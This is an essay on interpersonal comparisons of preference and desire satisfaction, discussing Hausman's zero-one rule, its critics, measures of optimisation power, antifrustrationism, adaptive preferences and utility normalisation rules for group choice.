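The philosopher Julius Sensat objected that chemists could make an obvious mistake with a rule like the zero-one rule. Suppose their thermometers have no common calibration, so they assign 0 to each liquid's freezing point and 1 to its boiling point. Ethanol freezes at about −114°C and boils at about 78°C, so at 20°C its value is about 0.7, while water's is 0.2, even though the ethanol isn't hotter than the water. Hausman replies that the ethanol would be hotter if "hot" meant how far a liquid is along the range from its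 freezing point to its boiling point, and that chemists who dislike this result need a better concept of heat. On his view, people who dislike the zero-one rule likewise need a better concept of welfare than preference satisfaction.

### Being satisfied and being well off

The zero-one rule goes back at least to Isbell in 1959, and before Hausman its defenders usually presented it as a fair way to treat people. Hausman's argument has no premise about fairness, whereas List's proposal to give everyone the same utility in deprivation and the same utility in saturation needs an ethical justification. Hausman thinks it follows from what preference satisfaction is that the tops of people's preference rankings are equal, and so are the bottoms. List notes that Hausman nevertheless denies that preference satisfaction gives utilitarian welfare economics the morally relevant notion of utility it requires.

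Hausman discusses four critics of the rule and thinks they have all found a fault in the idea that welfare is preference satisfaction. Peter Hammond objects that the rule rewards greed. Suppose an undemanding woman needs £10,000 a year to get 90 per cent of the way to her maximum preference satisfaction, and a greedy man needs £1 million to get equally far. A government that brought both of them to that level would give him a hundred times as much money. Hausman agrees that this would be unfair. But if welfare is just preference satisfaction, the two are equally well off at that level, and anyone who finds that incredible should give up that theory of welfare.

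John Rawls says the rule implies that people have similar capacities for satisfaction, and that a society could do great good by teaching its members simple, easily satisfied desires. Hausman replies that Rawls has confused a satisfied preference with a feeling of satisfaction. It may be wrong to call someone better off merely because she wants little, but the preference theory itself implies that she is. James Griffin objects that the rule is false because people don't all reach the same peaks and valleys. Hausman thinks that calling one peak higher than another assumes a measure of height that preferences don't supply.

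Amartya Sen points out that we could normalise in other ways, for example by making each person's utilities add up to 1. Suppose there are three outcomes, which Ira values at 0, 0.5 and 1 and Jill values at 0, 0 and 1. Dividing each person's numbers by their sum leaves Jill's top outcome at 1 but reduces Ira's to two thirds, because he also likes his second choice. Hausman objects that utilities scaled this way don't measure how fully anyone's preferences are satisfied. He seems right, since Ira has everything he wants when he gets his top outcome. Sen also wanted to allow for people with a lower capacity for satisfaction, and Hausman answers that such a capacity would have to be something other than a position in a ranking.

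Sevilla objects that the zero-one rule counts John, who is depressed at his best outcome, as equally well off as another man who is happy at his. To reply that nobody could be depressed at his own best outcome, a defender would have to assume a law connecting choices with states of mind. Sevilla argues that someone who turned to choices to avoid questions about other minds has no right to assume such a law.

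Hausman accepts objections of this kind and uses them to argue against the preference theory. If welfare is preference satisfaction, we have to compare people's welfare by the zero-one rule, and the resulting comparisons are not ethically acceptable. But nearly every moral view requires acceptable comparisons of people's good, because benevolence and justice depend on them. So either nearly every moral view is untenable or welfare is not preference satisfaction, and Hausman concludes that we should reject the preference theory.

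A defender of the theory could count only the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed. This might exclude both extravagant wants and extremely modest ones. Hausman grants that this partly answers the critics, but he still finds the results implausible. Economists sometimes say instead that preference satisfaction is only an indicator of welfare. Hausman replies that preference satisfaction is too hard to measure to be a good indicator, and that these economists still have to explain what welfare is.

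None of this is an objection to comparing degrees of fulfilment for their own sake. The greedy man and the undemanding woman, both at 0.9, are equally close to having everything they want, even if he is far better off.

### Does a position measure satisfaction?

Ruth Weintraub replied to Hausman in 1996 in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*. She argues that he has not shown the zero-one rule to be the only way of comparing preferences. She also questions his premise that a conception of well-being is untenable if it doesn't permit ethically acceptable comparisons, because that premise would undermine other plausible conceptions of the good. The view that welfare is pleasure seems to be one of them, since Jevons's doubts about comparing feelings would count against it. Hausman's result would then be less of a problem specific to the preference theory.

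Even if we treat two people's best outcomes as equal and their worst outcomes as equal, we can still question how we compare the outcomes in between. Suppose Ira and Jill care only about having more money, between £0 and £100, and each has £25. Ira would exchange it for any gamble with more than a 25 per cent chance of £100 and otherwise nothing. Jill is more cautious and would need more than a 50 per cent chance. Her degree of fulfilment is therefore 0.5 and his is 0.25, although they have the same amount of money and rank all sums in the same order.

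If Jill is cautious because £25 already gives her half of what she wants from money, the comparison is correct. If she simply dislikes risk, she may be no better satisfied than Ira. Their choices would be the same either way, so the measure needs something like Bernoulli's Hypothesis. Sevilla assumes that hypothesis to compare changes in one person's well-being, and credits Broome with the argument that such comparisons require it. David Mathers, commenting on Grilo's post, worried that the zero-one rule might break down if people would accept different odds between their best and worst experiences. D measures these odds, so differences in them are a problem only when they reflect an attitude to risk instead of how good the present outcome is.

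Another doubt is that equal scores don't show that two people want something equally strongly. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, describes two people who each have an option halfway up a scale from zero to one. Their choices would be the same even if one wanted his favourite option ten times as intensely as the other wanted hers. Hausman can accept this, because he compares only how fully preferences are satisfied, and a weak preference can be satisfied as completely as a strong one.

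Rossi later questioned whether a position measures satisfaction even for one person. *Degrees of Preference and Degrees of Preference Satisfaction* (2011) describes a standard view that someone's preferences are satisfied to the degree that she prefers what actually happens to the other prospects she has preferences about. Rossi rejects this view because it violates what he considers a fundamental intuition about degrees of satisfaction. If he is right, Hausman's argument fails at step 1. Jill's position would still show how she ranks what she has against the alternatives, but it would not by itself show how fully what she has satisfies her preferences.

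### Everything conceivable, or only what is feasible

A person's degree of fulfilment also depends on which alternatives we include. In Hausman's version, the scale covers everything the person has conceived of. Suppose Jill's life has a utility of 5, and the worst and best lives she has thought of have utilities of 0 and 10. Her degree of fulfilment is 0.5. She then reads about a form of torture, to which she assigns a utility of −90. Her life is now 95 units above the worst alternative on a 100-unit scale, so her degree of fulfilment rises to 0.95, although nothing else in her life has changed. If she had instead imagined a bliss with a utility of 100, it would have fallen to 0.05.

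Hausman concedes that his rule counts people who are good at imagining misery as better off and people who are good at imagining bliss as worse off. He again blames the preference theory, or the use of people's actual preferences. But the example is also a problem for someone who only wants to compare fulfilment, because reading the book doesn't seem to have brought Jill any closer to what she wants.

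One remedy is to use the same very large set of alternatives for everyone. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes how the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens assume that the alternatives include each person's best and worst within a "universal" set. Jill's reading then makes no difference, but she needs preferences about outcomes she has never considered. Including extreme outcomes may also give ordinary lives nearly equal scores. If the worst outcome is a thousand years of torture, Ann might refuse any gamble with more than a one in 1,000 chance of it even when she is destitute, which would put her at 0.999. Ben, who is comfortable, might be at 0.9995. Few people could report their preferences about such gambles accurately enough to make this difference reliable.

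The other remedy is to consider only feasible outcomes, which can reverse the comparison. Suppose Ann is choosing among flats in a city she loves, and Ben is choosing among shelters in a refugee camp. Each has a utility scale from 0 for the worst conceivable outcome to 100 for the best.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Worst feasible outcome | 80 | 10 |
| Best feasible outcome | 90 | 50 |
| Actual outcome | 82 | 40 |
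| Degree of fulfilment, everything conceivable | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Degree of fulfilment, feasible outcomes only | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Ann has one of the worse flats and Ben has one of the better shelters. Scoring them on the feasible range shows how well each did given the choices available, which may be what a housing officer wants to know. But it would be odd to say that Ben's preferences are better satisfied than Ann's, since he badly wants to leave the camp. Hausman's rule uses the full range. He distinguishes it from scoring the feasible options in a particular decision, and from David Gauthier's theory of bargaining, which compares the concessions people make.

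The feasible range is also a poor guide to who has more at stake. Rossi's 2006 paper quotes an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which two children have to share either clam chowder or tomato soup. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive. Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and doesn't much mind the chowder. If these are the only outcomes on the scale, each child goes from 0 to 1 by getting the preferred soup, so on this measure they have equal amounts to gain. But the children agree that Adam cares more, and they choose the chowder. A wider range of outcomes could also show that Adam has more to gain, if the difference between the soups covers a larger part of his scale than of Eve's.

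Even the feasible range depends on which options we include. When Ann and Ben were arguing over the house, the three plans were worth 0, 5 and 10 to Ben, so sharing put him at 0.5. Suppose they could also burn the house down, which is the worst outcome for both and worth −30 to him. Sharing then puts him at 35/40, or 0.875, if we include the fire, but he stays at 0.5 if we include only Pareto optimal plans. The same decision arises when we use range normalisation to weigh people in a group choice. *Quantifying Inefficiency* normalises over the Pareto optimal options and contrasts this with relative utilitarianism, which adds up utilities normalised over all the alternatives.

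### A bacterium and a human

Grilo rejected the zero-one rule because he thought it implied that moving one bacterium from its worst state to its best would be as good as doing the same for one human. Mathers replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences in a morally relevant sense. He accepted that the rule, combined with strict preference utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise the satisfaction of preferences), would probably give animals and humans the same moral weight. But he found it hard to see how else anyone could compare utilities, and suggested that the fault might lie with utilitarianism.

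A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poison may not have the preferences the rule requires, since those include consistent preferences among gambles. But suppose it does, with sugar at the top of its scale and poison at the bottom. The rule then implies that when the bacterium has sugar, its preferences are as fully satisfied as those of a woman who has the best life she can conceive of, because both are at 1.

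Broome raised a similar puzzle when he asked Hausman why the most intense blue should be as intense as the most intense anger. Hausman answered that if intensity means only a position on a cardinal scale, the two are equally intense, and that the odd thing is wanting to compare them. He claimed only to show how to make such comparisons, not to show that anyone should. One could give the same answer about the bacterium, which lacks nothing it wants.

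Grilo's conclusion about how good the two changes are needs the additional premise that equal gains in fulfilment are equally valuable. One can deny this premise and still accept the rule as a measure of fulfilment. The woman's gain might matter more because she is conscious, or because her wants concern other people's lives as well as her own. But then we have to decide how much more weight to give her gain, and neither her preferences nor the bacterium's determine that.

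## Agents that want almost nothing

The bacterium reached the top of its scale easily because it cares about so little. An agent that cared about nothing would be indifferent among all outcomes and all gambles over them. It would still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, since it could compare any two prospects and would always find them equally good. Its utility function would assign the same number to everything, so the formula for its degree of fulfilment would give 0/0.

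We could stipulate a value for an agent whose ranking has only one level. No outcome would suit it better than the actual one, which is a reason to give it 1. That would place it above everyone who lacks anything they want, even though none of its preferences has been satisfied. But no outcome would suit it worse either, which is an equally good reason to give it 0, the same value as people living through the worst thing they can conceive of. Since the agent is at both the top and the bottom of its ranking, on Hausman's view it would have to be exactly as satisfied as the luckiest agents and also as the unluckiest. His argument therefore works only for agents that prefer something to something else.

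Choosing 0.5 would be just as arbitrary. It seems best to say that a wholly indifferent agent has no degree of fulfilment, just as a candidate has no percentage mark for an exam with no questions. A group that bargains by Nash's rule has to leave such an agent out, because its gain is zero at every option, which makes the product of the members' gains zero at every option too.

Another agent, L, prefers any outcome in which a certain lamp is on to any outcome in which it is off, and is otherwise indifferent. Its utility is 1 with the lamp on and 0 with it off. The lamp is on, so L's degree of fulfilment is 1, and nobody has to stipulate this score. If someone switched the lamp off, the score would drop to 0, and L would refuse any gamble that risked this. Both agents have near-empty utility functions, but only L has a preference that could have gone unsatisfied.

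### Wanting something only slightly

With the lamp lit, L's degree of fulfilment stays at 1 however small a positive number we multiply its utilities by. If we multiply them by a millionth, for example, the lit lamp is worth 0.000001 and the dark one still 0, so the score is 0.000001/0.000001, which is 1. This is a positive affine transformation, so L's preferences haven't changed. The function becomes constant only when the multiplier reaches 0, and the score then goes from 1 to 0/0, so L doesn't gradually become the indifferent agent as its utilities shrink.

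Continuity can't supply the missing value either. If we shrink the utilities of an agent just like L whose lamp is off, its score stays at 0, while the score of an agent that starts at 0.9 stays at 0.9. Both agents approach the same constant utility function, but their scores remain different.

An agent can be almost indifferent between two outcomes when there is a third to compare them with. Carla is almost indifferent between two brands of tea if the utility gap between them is a tiny fraction of the gap between tea and milk. But no agent can be almost indifferent to everything, because then there is no larger gap to compare with. When people say that a man hardly wants anything, they usually mean that he would rather stay on the sofa than get up for it, and his utility function includes that preference. L has no competing want, so it can look obsessive even though it wants almost nothing.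 It would press a button that raised the chance of the lamp staying on from 99 per cent to 99.0001 per cent, even if the button also burned down the next town.

### One want and ten

Suppose a second agent, T, wants ten yes-or-no conditions to hold, one of which is that the same lamp be on. T gives them equal weight, and how much each matters to T doesn't depend on which of the others hold. T is therefore indifferent between nine of them holding for certain and a gamble with a 0.9 chance of all ten and a 0.1 chance of none. Nine of the ten hold, including the lamp condition.

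L has the higher degree of fulfilment, at 1 against 0.9 for T. We could instead subtract the number of frustrated wants from the number of satisfied ones, which gives L 1 − 0 = 1 and T 9 − 1 = 8. Or we could measure how rare it would be for things to go at least this well for each agent. Suppose the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no conditions are equally likely. The lamp is on in 512 of them, so half the outcomes are at least as good for L as the actual one. For T, one combination satisfies all ten conditions and ten satisfy exactly nine, so only 11 of the 1,024 are at least as good. To express these shares in bits, we take the base-two logarithm of 1,024/512 for L and of 1,024/11 for T.

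| Measure | L | T | Wholly indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction (degree of fulfilment) | 1 | 0.9 | Undefined |
| Total (satisfied minus frustrated wants) | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Rarity of doing at least this well | 1 bit | About 6.5 bits | 0 bits |

We can calculate the fraction from only an agent's preferences and a best and worst outcome, but the total requires a way to count wants, which a utility function doesn't provide. Suppose L cares about how long the lamp is on during a certain hour, and every minute matters equally. We could say that L has one want, which a full hour of light satisfies, or sixty wants of a minute each. L makes the same choices among gambles under either description, and if the lamp stays on for the whole hour, its degree of fulfilment is 1 under both. But its total is 1 under the first description and 60 under the second, which is more than T's 8.

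Counting each want as 1 also assumes that L wants the lamp as strongly as T wants each of its ten conditions. If L's want is more than eight times as strong, L has the higher total. The total therefore assumes a comparison of strength between agents, which Jevons said nobody could make.

Another difficulty is that a preference for light over dark could be a desire for light or an aversion to the dark. Suppose every want in the example is really an aversion, and that avoiding something one hates is worth 0 and suffering it is worth −1. L's total is then 0, which is higher than T's total of −1. The two agents would still make the same choices.

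### Rarity and achievement

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the rarity measure in work on intelligence, to quantify how powerfully an agent steers the world towards what it prefers. His *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) calculates the fraction of all outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, and takes the base-two logarithm of its reciprocal. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes has 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

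This calculation uses only the order of the agent's preferences, so it gives the same result however we rescale the utilities, even by squaring them. Hausman had objected that an outcome's place in an ordinal ranking depends on how we count outcomes. Yudkowsky's measure answers this objection by requiring a stated distribution over outcomes, but the result then depends on which distribution we choose. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which can describe what we would expect if the agent did nothing. Suppose that without intervention the lamp would be on only one time in 1,000, while each of T's other nine conditions would hold 99 times in 100. With the same preferences and outcomes as before, L now has about 10 bits and T has about 0.13, because T would probably have had nine conditions anyway.

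Even when outcomes are equally likely, an agent's maximum score depends on how much it wants. L can never score more than 1 bit. If only six of T's ten conditions held, 386 of the 1,024 combinations would be at least as good for it, which gives about 1.4 bits. T would therefore outscore L with four wants unmet, even though L has everything it wants. One early reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that the figure seemed to depend mostly on the size of the problem space. That is a fair objection to using it as a measure of satisfaction, but Yudkowsky wanted to measure the power to hit a small target. Even measuring achievement requires evidence about what caused the outcome, because T may have inherited a house in which nine of its conditions already held, and somebody else may have switched on L's lamp.

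To a wholly indifferent agent, all outcomes are equally good, so the share of outcomes at least as good as the actual one is 1, and log₂ 1 = 0. The agent scores zero because no outcome can be improbably good for it. The score doesn't measure whether the agent is badly off.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed a related definition that applies to a whole pattern of behaviour, called a policy. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of prior beliefs such that, for every policy π′ that does at least as well by U,

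C(π′) ≥ C(U) + (cost of the beliefs) + g.

Here C measures complexity, including the computing time and memory a program needs, and the term for the beliefs measures how far they depart from a standard starting point. So g is high when acting well takes a much more complex program than stating the goal and the beliefs does. Kosoy notes that once we fix the goal and the beliefs, g is essentially Yudkowsky's measure applied to policies, with simpler policies treated as more probable. If U is constant, every policy does equally well, including the simplest one, so g can't be much above zero.

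The later paper *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) reaches a similar result in a different way. It defines a decision as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision by assuming it optimises that function. If the function is constant, every choice is optimal, so the assumption doesn't help us predict which choice will be made.

These definitions also bear on L, because we can attribute a single satisfied want to almost anything. We could give a stone a utility function that assigns 1 to lying where it lies and 0 to everything else, and its degree of fulfilment would be 1. Kosoy starts from the point that any behaviour is optimal for some utility function, since we can write one that rewards exactly that behaviour. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that always lands heads. We can say that it always lands heads without adding that it wants to.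 If L fetches a new bulb when the old one fails, resets the fuse after a power cut and moves the lamp when the roof leaks, its want explains all three actions. If L is a lamp soldered to a battery, attributing a want to it explains nothing, and the stone's perfect score is no reason to think that stones do better than T.

### Whether a satisfied want is better than none

T's higher total depends on the assumption that it is good to have a want and satisfy it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit questioned this with an example about addiction. Someone offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes extremely painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. The doses give no pleasure, but you will always have plenty. Few people would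 accept the offer, yet a theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that the addiction would improve your life, since it would give you a strong desire every day and satisfy it.

The case is also a problem for the fraction. Suppose T accepts and, over ninety mornings, gains ninety new wants, each satisfied and each as strong as its old ones. Its total rises from 8 to 98. Its fraction also rises, from 9/10 to 99/100, because the one frustrated want is now a smaller share of its wants. L's fraction would not rise, but only because it is already 1.

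Parfit thought that the case favoured theories that count only global desires, which are desires about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. Most people would rather not live as addicts, however reliable the supply, so on such a theory the addiction makes their lives worse. The theory is less informative about agents like L, which have no view about what kind of life to lead. L would accept or refuse the drug depending on how it affected the lamp.

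A more radical answer, which Fehige (1998) defends in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* and calls antifrustrationism, is that having a preference and satisfying it is exactly as good as not having the preference, other things being equal. Fehige imagines painting the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. Kate now has one more satisfied preference, but it is hard to believe that this has done her any good. On this view, we should minimise frustration rather than maximise satisfaction.

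Antifrustrationism also protects people from some kinds of interference. Suppose all ten of T's conditions hold, and one of them is that nobody tampers with its wants. If we implant three easy wants and satisfy them, we lower the total by 2 by frustrating that condition, but we also add 3. The tampering therefore counts as worthwhile if we judge by the total, which rises by 1. For Fehige, it made things worse, because the new satisfied wants count for nothing and a preference that had been satisfied is now frustrated.

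On this view, L scores 0 and T scores −1 in the original comparison. The wholly indifferent agent also scores 0, the highest possible score. Fehige is discussing how good a world is, given the preferences in it, rather than which of two agents is better off, but the consequence is similar. A world where a billion people have nearly everything they want, but one of them is caught in the rain without an umbrella, comes out worse than a world with no preferences. Someone who finds this incredible can still agree about Kate. Perhaps satisfying a want is good when the person already had it, would endorse it, or wants something worth wanting. A wish for a red tree that comes from a pill meets none of these conditions, but an agent's utility function doesn't record where its wants came from.

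### Giving wants up and taking them on

People also stop wanting things. In Aesop's fable, the fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to discuss adaptive preferences, which adjust to what a person can get. Suppose T can't bring about its tenth condition and stops caring about it. Every measure then improves, although nothing in T's surroundings has changed. T's fraction rises from 0.9 to 1, its total from 8 to 9, and Fehige's count from −1 to 0. Its rarity score rises from about 6.5 bits to 9, because only 2 of the 1,024 combinations satisfy the nine remaining conditions.

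That may be the right result for T, since people who give up a hopeless ambition are often glad of it. Philosophers such as Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worry about a person who has been deprived for so long that she has learned to want very little. Suppose she once had ten wants like T's, only two of them satisfied, and has since given up the other eight. Her fraction has risen from 0.2 to 1, which ranks her above T, who has nine of ten conditions satisfied. Her total has also risen, from −6 to 2, so both measures count her resignation as an improvement, but her total is still well below T's 8. A government that used the fraction to decide who needed help would pass her over.

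The same government would send its help to T, even if T's tenth want were for a rare wine that T had deliberately learned to like. Writers on equality call this the problem of expensive tastes, and Hammond's greedy man was an example of it. Peffer (1998), in *What is to be Distributed?*, considers four principles from the debate about equality that Sen began in 1979: equality of welfare, of opportunity for welfare, of resources, and of opportunity for resources. If welfare is the fraction, equality of welfare requires us to buy T its wine or make L worse off. Equality of resources gives L and T the same budget and lets them decide what to want. A supporter of equal opportunity for welfare would ask whether T could have avoided acquiring the taste.

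None of these principles helps the woman who gave up eight wants unless it uses something besides her present preferences. We could ask what she would want if she had grown up with more, or look at what she has, such as food, schooling and legal rights. Both approaches plausibly explain what is wrong with her situation, but the second does not measure how well preferences are fulfilled.

### Desires with a strength of their own

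So far, "want" has covered both preference and desire. An agent that prefers the lamp on ranks that outcome above the lamp being off. An agent that desires the lamp to be on has an attitude to that one state of affairs, and the attitude might be strong or weak in itself. Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, argues that comparing preference satisfaction across people faces a serious conceptual problem that comparing desire satisfaction doesn't. Barrett thinks no existing solution overcomes this problem, because none explains how comparisons of preference satisfaction could be objective.

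If desires do have strengths, an agent can be almost indifferent to everything. As the strength of L's desire for the lamp falls from 1 to 0.1 and then to 0.001, so does L's total, which reaches 0 when the desire disappears. There is no sudden step like the one from 1 to 0/0, and the wholly indifferent agent scores 0 without any special rule. If T's desires each have a strength of 1, T is ahead of L unless L's desire has a strength of at least 8, so a rough idea of the strengths may be enough to compare them.

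Choices don't reveal the strengths, so the evidence for them would have to come from somewhere else, such as feelings or the workings of the mind. Barrett claims only that we can make a limited range of objective comparisons, but sees reasons to hope for more. A follower of Jevons would say that the difficulty is now finding evidence for the comparison rather than explaining what it means. That would still be progress, since Hausman defended the zero-one rule by arguing that there is nothing to compare beyond an agent's place in its own ranking.

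In a 2021 paper, Willem van der Deijl and Huub Brouwer accept that subjectivists, who hold that a person's good depends on her own attitudes, should turn from preferences to desires. But they argue that no way of combining satisfied and frustrated desires gives believable results when people gain or lose desires. They compare two such ways, a fraction and a total, using several imaginary people whose desires are all equally strong.

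Bill is very rich and has 50 desires for things like sports cars and massages, all satisfied. Eve lives calmly, sees her friends and has 10 desires, all satisfied. If well-being is measured by the fraction of desires satisfied, they are equally well off. If it is measured by the total number satisfied, Bill is five times as well off as Eve, which van der Deijl and Brouwer find implausible. Will is like Bill but has 60 desires, of which 51 are satisfied. Van der Deijl and Brouwer's version of the total adds up satisfied desires and deducts only for things a person is averse to, so it makes Will better off than Bill. But Will seems to have gained little except frustration, and he would seem to benefit from losing his nine unmet desires.

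The fraction handles Will better, since it gives him 0.85 and Bill 1. It fails for Mark, who is depressed and no longer wants anything except to sit on the couch and watch videos. He can do that all day, so his fraction is 1, the same as Eve's. Van der Deijl and Brouwer also discuss prisoners in Nazi concentration camps whom the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl described as so apathetic that threats and punishments no longer moved them. The philosopher Ian Tully had argued that these prisoners had no desires left to frustrate. If he is right, the fraction's denominator is zero, as it is for an agent with a constant utility function. Having no score was acceptable for an imaginary agent, but these prisoners were plainly in a terrible state, and freeing them and caring for them would have made them better off.

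The total gives the prisoners a low score, but Van der Deijl and Brouwer reply that it does so in a way subjectivists can't accept. Subjectivists hold that nothing can be good or bad for a person unless she cares about it. The total implies that Mark became worse off when he lost his desire to play tennis, even though he now doesn't care about tennis or about having lost the desire.

Barrett (2021) replies in *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being* that a totalist theory of desire satisfaction avoids these objections. It avoids at least the one about Will if frustrated desires count against the total, as they did for T. Will then has 51 − 9 = 42, which is less than Bill's 50, and he would gain 9 by losing his unmet desires. A totalist can also answer the objection about Mark by separating what is good for him from how much good his life contains. Playing tennis was good for him only while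 he wanted to play. His life now contains less that is good for him, but that doesn't imply that tennis would be good for him today.

This answer works better for Mark than for the prisoners. A total of 0 puts the prisoners level with an agent who has five satisfied desires and five frustrated ones of the same strength, and who could be living an ordinary life. To put the prisoners lower, a totalist would have to find desires or aversions they still had despite their apathy, or count something other than desire, such as suffering. Bill's fivefold lead over Eve also remains. A totalist could say that Eve's desires are stronger than Bill's, or that a settled life with friends satisfies many desires she never thinks about, but both replies would need evidence.

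Barrett briefly suggests that the totalist theory may also be able to deal with adaptive desires. The figures for the deprived woman partly support this, since her total stayed well below T's after she gave up most of her desires. The theory still implies that she gained by giving them up, but this is easier to accept because she would have gained far more by satisfying them. Giving up eight desires raised her total only to 2, while ten satisfied desires would have raised it to 10.

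Mark has what he wants, so the fraction measures his fulfilment correctly. But if we compare agents to decide whom to help, a measure that scores Mark and Eve equally will often lead us to help the wrong person. We can use the total instead only if desires have strengths that we can estimate.

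## Normalisation rules

Under Harsanyi's theorem, a group should maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but the theorem does not determine the weights. A normalisation rule calculates each member's weight from the members' utility functions. The group can use such a rule if it has to make a decision before anyone has estimated how strongly its members want things.

The members of a group must all use the same weights, whatever those are. Suppose Ann can raise her own utility by 1 by reducing Ben's by 2, and Ben can raise his by 1 by reducing Ann's by 2. If Ann gives Ben's units a weight of 0.4 relative to hers, and Ben gives them a weight of 3, both will act, and each will end up 1 worse off than if neither had. No single weight would approve both actions. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) argues for this reason that all parties to a bargain must maximise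 the same weighted sum to reach a Pareto optimal agreement. It adds that every point on the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto optimal outcomes, maximises the sum for some set of weights. A group that adopts a normalisation rule is therefore choosing a point on the frontier.

### Three formulas

Take a list of options with a probability p(x) for each option x. An agent's mean utility m is the sum of p(x) · u(x) over the list. Her variance σ² is the sum of p(x) · [u(x) − m]², and its square root σ is the standard deviation. The three rules are:

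Range: û(x) = [u(x) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)]

Variance: û(x) = [u(x) − m] / σ

Mean-to-maximum: û(x) = [u(x) − m] / [u(best) − m]

Subtracting a constant from an agent's utilities doesn't affect which option has the largest sum, so her weight is 1 divided by her denominator. An agent who is indifferent between all the options has a denominator of zero and needs an exception, but she has no preference about what the group chooses.

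Range normalisation uses the formula for the degree of fulfilment and treats the move from the worst option to the best as worth the same to everybody. Economists call adding up the results "relative utilitarianism". Mean-to-maximum normalisation equalises the gain from getting one's favourite option instead of one drawn at random. Variance normalisation equalises the typical distance between an option's utility and the average utility.

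The philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned the mean-to-maximum rule only to show that the choice of range was arbitrary. Sen's rule of making each person's utilities add up to 1 had served the same purpose. If everyone has the same number of options, Sen's rule amounts to equalising the distance from the worst option to the mean.

### An option that nobody would choose

Ann and Ben have four equally likely options:

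| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both scales already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation does not change them. The sums are 1.00 for a, 1.05 for b, 1.00 for c and 0 for d, so the group chooses b.

Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is about 0.426 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. The total for a is 1/0.426, or about 2.35, and the total for b is 0.05/0.426 + 1/0.5, or about 2.12, so the group chooses a. Ben's utilities are split evenly between the top and bottom of his scale, which gives them the largest possible standard deviation and so lowers his weight.

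Now add a fifth option, e, which is worth 0 to Ann and −1 to Ben. Nobody would choose it, since d is just as good for Ann and better for Ben. But it widens Ben's range to 2, so range normalisation halves his weight. Option a now scores 1 for Ann and 0.50 for Ben, a total of 1.50, while b still totals 1.05, so the group switches from b to a.

The choice between a and b depends only on the ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's. When b replaces a, Ann loses 0.95 and Ben gains 1, so a wins if the ratio is more than 1/0.95, or about 1.053. The table gives the ratio and the winning option for each rule.

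| Options on the list | Range | Variance | Mean-to-maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 1.00 (b) | 1.17 (a) | 0.68 (b) |
| a, b, c, d, e | 2.00 (a) | 1.89 (a) | 1.01 (b) |
| a, b, c | 1.00 (b) | 1.02 (b) | 0.51 (b) |

The last row shows that variance normalisation can depend on the list even when range normalisation doesn't. Removing d, another option no one would choose, leaves both ranges unchanged but changes the variances enough to switch the choice from a to b. Whoever draws up the list can therefore influence the result under either rule. With range normalisation, Ann would benefit from suggesting e simply because Ben would hate it.

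### Why other options might matter

Arrow's independence condition rules out this kind of influence, but it also prevents a group from using any information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, quote an argument that any empirical comparison of preference strength has to use other alternatives. To say that Ann prefers x to y more strongly than Ben prefers y to x, we have to see how each of them ranks x and y against something else. They therefore weaken Arrow's axioms, chiefly by letting the group's ranking respond to preference strength, and prove that range normalisation followed by addition is the only rule that satisfies the weakened axioms.

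Peitler and Schlag (2024) illustrate the point in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* with a case about five kindergarten children. Under x, four of the children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we normalise over x and y alone, each child has one option at 1 and the other at 0, so x wins by 4 to 1. Suppose we also include unavailable outcomes in which one of the other four dies and everyone else gets 1,001 toys. If each child's scale now runs from 0 for death to 1 for life with 1,001 toys, life with 1,000 toys might be at 0.999. Then x scores 4 and y scores 4.995, because the wider scale reflects how little one toy matters compared with a life.

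Their axioms make it clearer where range normalisation comes from. They require the group to have von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences, to respect unanimous preferences and to ignore who holds which preference. They also define an option as comparable to a set of others if each person is indifferent between it and some gamble over that set, which can be a different gamble for each person. Two theorems follow, provided that there are at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people:

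- If removing comparable options from the menu never changes how the group ranks the rest, and preferences about options outside the menu never matter, the group must add up utilities normalised over the menu.
- If the menu never matters, and preferences about comparable options outside it never matter, the group must add up utilities normalised over all possible options.

In the example, d is comparable to a, b and c, because Ann is indifferent between d and c and Ben is indifferent between d and a. The first theorem therefore excludes variance normalisation, which changes its choice when d is removed. The theorem allows e to matter, since no gamble over the other options is as bad for Ben as e. But someone who favours variance normalisation can reply that accepting the axiom in effect means assuming that an option has no bearing on the weights unless it extends someone's range, which is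 much of what is in dispute.

Peitler and Schlag also defend the use of the menu with an example from Sen. Someone at dinner may decline the last apple in the basket but take one if there are two. His preference between an apple and nothing depends on the menu, but it isn't irrational. However, the second apple changes what taking an apple means, because he no longer deprives anyone else. Adding e doesn't change what a or b would be like for Ann or Ben, so it is harder to see why it should reverse the choice between them.

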